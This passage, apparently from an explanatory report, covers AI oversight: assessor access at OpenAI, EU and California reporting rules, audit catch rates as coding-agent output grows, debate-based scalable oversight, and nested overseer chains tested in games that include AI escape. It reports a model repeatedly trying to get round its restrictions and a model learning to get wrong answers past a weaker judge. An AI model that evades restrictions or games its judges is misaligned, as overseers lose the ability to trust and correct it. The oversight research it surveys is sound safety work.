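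The publication terms differ as well. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Transluce controls its own report apart from redactions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about those models, even though internal monitoring matters most for them. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

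OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

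The criticism about messages is serious. Logs can record that an engineer closed an alert after two minutes, but a conversation between colleagues is more likely to reveal that everyone on the team closes that kind of alert without reading it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for a security hole that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a low catch rate, which outsiders may need to know about while it is still low.

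### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals most directly with human oversight. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A coding agent that speeds up a login page would probably not count as high-risk, so the software company's audits would be voluntary.

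Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Those who sign agree to adopt a safety framework, assess and reduce the risks, report on their models to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework under the code.

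The same document is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which TensorFeed says has been in effect since January 1, 2026. The law covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. All covered developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

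Neither the two EU instruments nor the California law sets a minimum catch rate for monitors or auditors. Companies with a duty to report incidents can report only those they notice, so a developer with poor detection may have less to report than a careful one. Regulators who compare developers by their number of incidents would therefore favour those with poor detection unless they also asked how each one tests its detection. The federal bills on frontier AI introduced in the US Congress in late 2026 had not become law by early December.

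Shared reports would also give companies more incidents to replay than their own records contain. But Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed from public information had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

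## What happens when AI work outgrows its human reviewers

So far we have assumed that the software company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and that its engineers can understand any action they have time to read. Both assumptions may fail as AI systems improve. Hiring more auditors helps when there is too much work to read, but not when the work is too difficult for any of them to judge.

### More work than people can read

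Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's share prospectus, cited in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported eightfold growth per engineer.

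The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and a company selling shares has a reason to choose an impressive measure. The jump from eightfold to 45-fold may partly reflect a different way of counting. More code is also not the same as more useful work. When the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code, Anthropic's research staff estimated that their output had grown about fourfold.

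The number of flags may not grow as fast as the amount of code. But if flags rose 45-fold and the number of auditors stayed the same, a team that once audited every flag would audit only about 2 percent of them (1 ÷ 45).

At a threshold of 70, the software company's daily flags would rise from 407 to about 18,300, and auditing them all would take about 570 people instead of 13. Each audit would still be worth its cost, because the same share of flags would be true. The company's problem would be finding and training several hundred auditors.

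If the company kept its 500 audits a day, it could raise the threshold to 90, which would produce about 630 flags a day. The engineers would find about 114 of the day's 450 harmful actions. The share they catch would fall from 56 to 25 percent, a much smaller drop than the fall to 2 percent suggests, because the engineers would be auditing the most suspicious cases. But harmful actions that get through would rise from about four a day to about 336. This estimate is shaky because it relies on a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 that the company calculated from a single false alarm.

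Human review already seems to be declining. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects has grown while the number of human review comments per line has fallen. Code from automated accounts gets far fewer comments still. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but some people at AI companies say they read less code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand.

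*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, because it can free researchers to spend more time on review and because agents leave much fuller records than human colleagues do. But researchers may spend the extra time building more capable models instead, and they may no longer know the code in enough detail to spot errors. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A company that gives all its programming to agents may therefore find it harder to recruit good auditors later.

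*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes handling the volume of AI work by having people make decisions instead of reviewing changes, because there are far fewer decisions. The software company's engineers could decide once that no agent may alter what the security log records, and a program could enforce that rule on every edit. This would replace many audits, but only for problems that somebody had anticipated.

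Bodkin and colleagues suggest slowing the work down when people no longer understand it. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis examination. If they can't, they have to pause its development and any release that depends on it until they can. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

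A sample of such audits would take far less time than reviewing every change and would give teams a reason to keep reading their agents' work. Nobody yet knows how often teams would fail the audits or how much the audits would slow them down. The proposal doesn't require people to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry understands, so it offers less protection when nobody can understand the work.

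### Work that people can read but not judge

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that handles simultaneous payments in the company's database. The new version is faster and passes every test. An engineer reads all 200 lines and understands each of them, but can't tell whether the code might charge a customer twice when two payments arrive in an unusual order.

An auditor who can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones condemns both at the same rate, so the verdict doesn't change the odds that an action was harmful.

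*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have answers that experts can verify and agree on, while fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but they systematically misjudge others. The paper's main example is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a more capable model that nobody can safely try out in a dangerous situation.

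Some researchers argue that reviewers could miss serious errors in AI-written safety research even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Training a model on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who has only worked with human colleagues might not think to check file names.

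Errors can also arise when people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. Studies by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time won't see the problem.

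Other sciences correct such errors through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overoptimistic safety assessment might be discovered only after a company had deployed a dangerous model.

### Results that a computer can check

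The problem is much smaller when a computer can check the result. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. It works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and even if no person could follow it. Checking also takes little enough computing power to run on every result, so it helps when there is too much work for people to review as well as when the work is too hard for them.

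The software company could require the agent to prove that no order of payments can lead to a double charge. The engineer would then have to understand the statement being proved, which might be a few lines long, instead of the proof, which might run to thousands of lines. The statement still has to be written carefully, because if it covered double charges but left out lost payments, the agent could prove it and the new version might still lose a customer's money.

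Many audit questions can't be written as statements to prove. For example, no proof can settle whether a user who asked an agent to delete "all emails from the last month" wanted to keep the ones from the bank. For those questions, the company needs either an auditor who can judge the case or a way to help one who can't.

### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems, usually with help from other AI systems. An AI-written summary is a simple form of this help, but it makes the auditor rely on a single account.

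In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The idea is that people can often confirm a flaw that they could not have found. If one system defends the payment code and the other names a sequence of payments that charges a customer twice, the engineer can run that sequence to check.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer before a judge. An engineer who relies on one AI system's explanation of a flagged action is in much the same position as that judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier research with human consultants, in which judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

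Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy on non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

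Debate clearly helped these participants, but 57.6 percent accuracy is still poor when guessing would give 50 percent. The debate group also started below 50 percent, which gave it more room to improve. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, at 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that fall may have been chance.

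Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution and another criticised it. Debate worked better than consultancy in three pairings, where the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible because a critic no more accurate than the judge has little to add.

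Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests that an audit could include one short critique of the flagged action with little extra effort. A capable model that had no part in the work could write the critique, and the engineer could test its claims.

Debate between models may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

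Developers can also use debate during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and used a weaker model to judge whether its answers were right. When the model only had to convince this judge, it soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers also rewarded a critic for convincing it that answers were wrong.

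The method worked only with a limit on the length of critiques, which the researchers set at 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every argument by writing more. A long, fluent case against a harmless action could sway an auditor in the same way, so a company that uses AI critics should keep their critiques short.

These experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise can't tell whether the judge was right. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate will solve the problem for fuzzy research tasks. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones more easily, and no existing method is good at recombining answers that are uncertain and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't. The software company could have its web developers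 audit the payment code, with and without an AI critic, and compare their verdicts with a database expert's.

### Chains of AI overseers

If an AI system is too capable for people to oversee, they might oversee a weaker one and have it oversee the stronger one. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on.

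Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the scores:

overseer's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

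With equal scores the chance is 50 percent. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, it is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

A chain of overseers replaces one large capability gap with several small ones, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the task favours the overseer. The table shows the formula's results for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, assuming that skill at the task rises point for point with general ability.

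| Overseer's advantage when both are equally capable | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If the task gives the overseer no advantage, a longer chain only adds chances to fail. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, a chain of two steps works better than a chain of one or four.

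Engels and colleagues had language models play four games to see how ability translates into skill at oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a hidden flaw. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company. From the results, they calculated how often the best chain of overseers would succeed with a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

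| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would also be right half the time. The estimated rates are even lower for more capable systems.

The researchers calculated these numbers from games with a single overseer and never ran a whole chain, so the numbers should not be read as forecasts. The models were also playing assigned roles, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The study is more useful as a guide to which oversight tasks are worth building. These are tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which the overseer's skill grows faster with ability than its opponent's skill does.

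Even a good chain of oversight has to succeed with every new generation of models. If it had a 90 percent chance of success each time, the chance that it had never failed would drop below half by the seventh generation (0.9⁷ is about 48 percent).

### Overseers that nobody has verified

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap. The problem is worse in a chain of overseers, where an unnoticed fault in an early one can affect every later one. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) adds that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch because the two are built in similar ways, so both may fail on the same case. It recommends using varied sources of evidence and giving supervisors separate powers. The software company could take its monitor from a different developer than its agents, though the two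 may still miss the same problems if they learned from similar data.

People can check an AI overseer by auditing a random sample of its verdicts. The sample's precision hardly depends on the total number of verdicts, so the 30,000 clean audits that limit missed harm to 1 in 10,000 actions at 100,000 actions a day would also do so at 4.5 million. Random audits therefore scale better than audits of every flag. But at the higher volume, the same limit would allow about 450 missed harmful actions a day instead of ten. Random audits also don't help with work that the auditors can't judge.

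Bengio and colleagues describe another kind of overseer, an AI system that pursues no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates a safety specification, and the company would block the action if the probability was too high. It should have less reason to side with the agent, but the company would still have to check whether its estimates were accurate.

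They also warn that scalable oversight can speed up progress in capabilities. If developers can get reliable feedback on tasks that people can't judge, they can train models to do those tasks better, which may produce systems that people can't monitor. Bengio and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean work said to be motivated by safety that brings no net safety benefit. Both effects appeared in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where debate kept the judge reliable and also raised the model's best score in mathematics by about two percentage points. A judge that is harder to fool improves safety, but a company could use that improvement to justify training a more dangerous model.

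### Whether audits buy time or false assurance

The main argument for monitoring and auditing systems that may be misaligned is that it provides more time and evidence. OpenAI makes this argument about its long-running model, whose unwanted behaviour was discovered while only a limited number of staff were using it.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened, and he accepts control as one layer of defence. He objects that, although the new safeguards caught more of the model's attempts to get round its restrictions, OpenAI did not show that the model was no longer inclined to make them. He thinks a company that keeps patching individual failures is "sitting on a time bomb", but one that uses such incidents to find the underlying problem may succeed.

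OpenAI could reply that it addressed a cause by training the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the real problem and suspects the model puts its goal ahead of its instructions. He suggests that the right response to frequent attempts might be to abandon the model and rethink its training, though he concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

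Growth in volume strengthens his argument. Suppose the software company raises its overall catch rate from 68 to 90 percent while its agents' work grows 45-fold and they behave as before. Harmful actions that get through would rise from about three a day to 45. To get back to three at that catch rate, the company would have to improve the agents so that harmful actions are about 14 times as rare. With better detection alone, it would have to catch more than 99 percent of them.

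Audits can help with that improvement if the company investigates why its agents misbehave. A company that wants to show it is using the time well should therefore publish how often its agents attempt something harmful and how often it stops them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot provide the protection these policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed algorithms look safe enough for important decisions. They also shift the blame for any harm from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff who have little power over it.

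Green was writing about government decisions, but Anthropic's testers let through 86 percent of dangerous commands, which supports his concern about oversight that exists mainly on paper. His argument is weaker against a company that measures how much its auditors catch and restricts its agents when that is too little. His criticism would apply in full to a law that required a human reviewer without requiring that measurement.

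Even with good measurements, it can be unclear who is to blame when an audit misses a harmful action. The engineer who cleared it after 15 minutes of reading is easy to identify. But managers decided how many auditors to hire, where to set the threshold and how much work to give the agents. If they let the work grow 45-fold without adding auditors, they should be held responsible for harm that the auditors had no time to look for.
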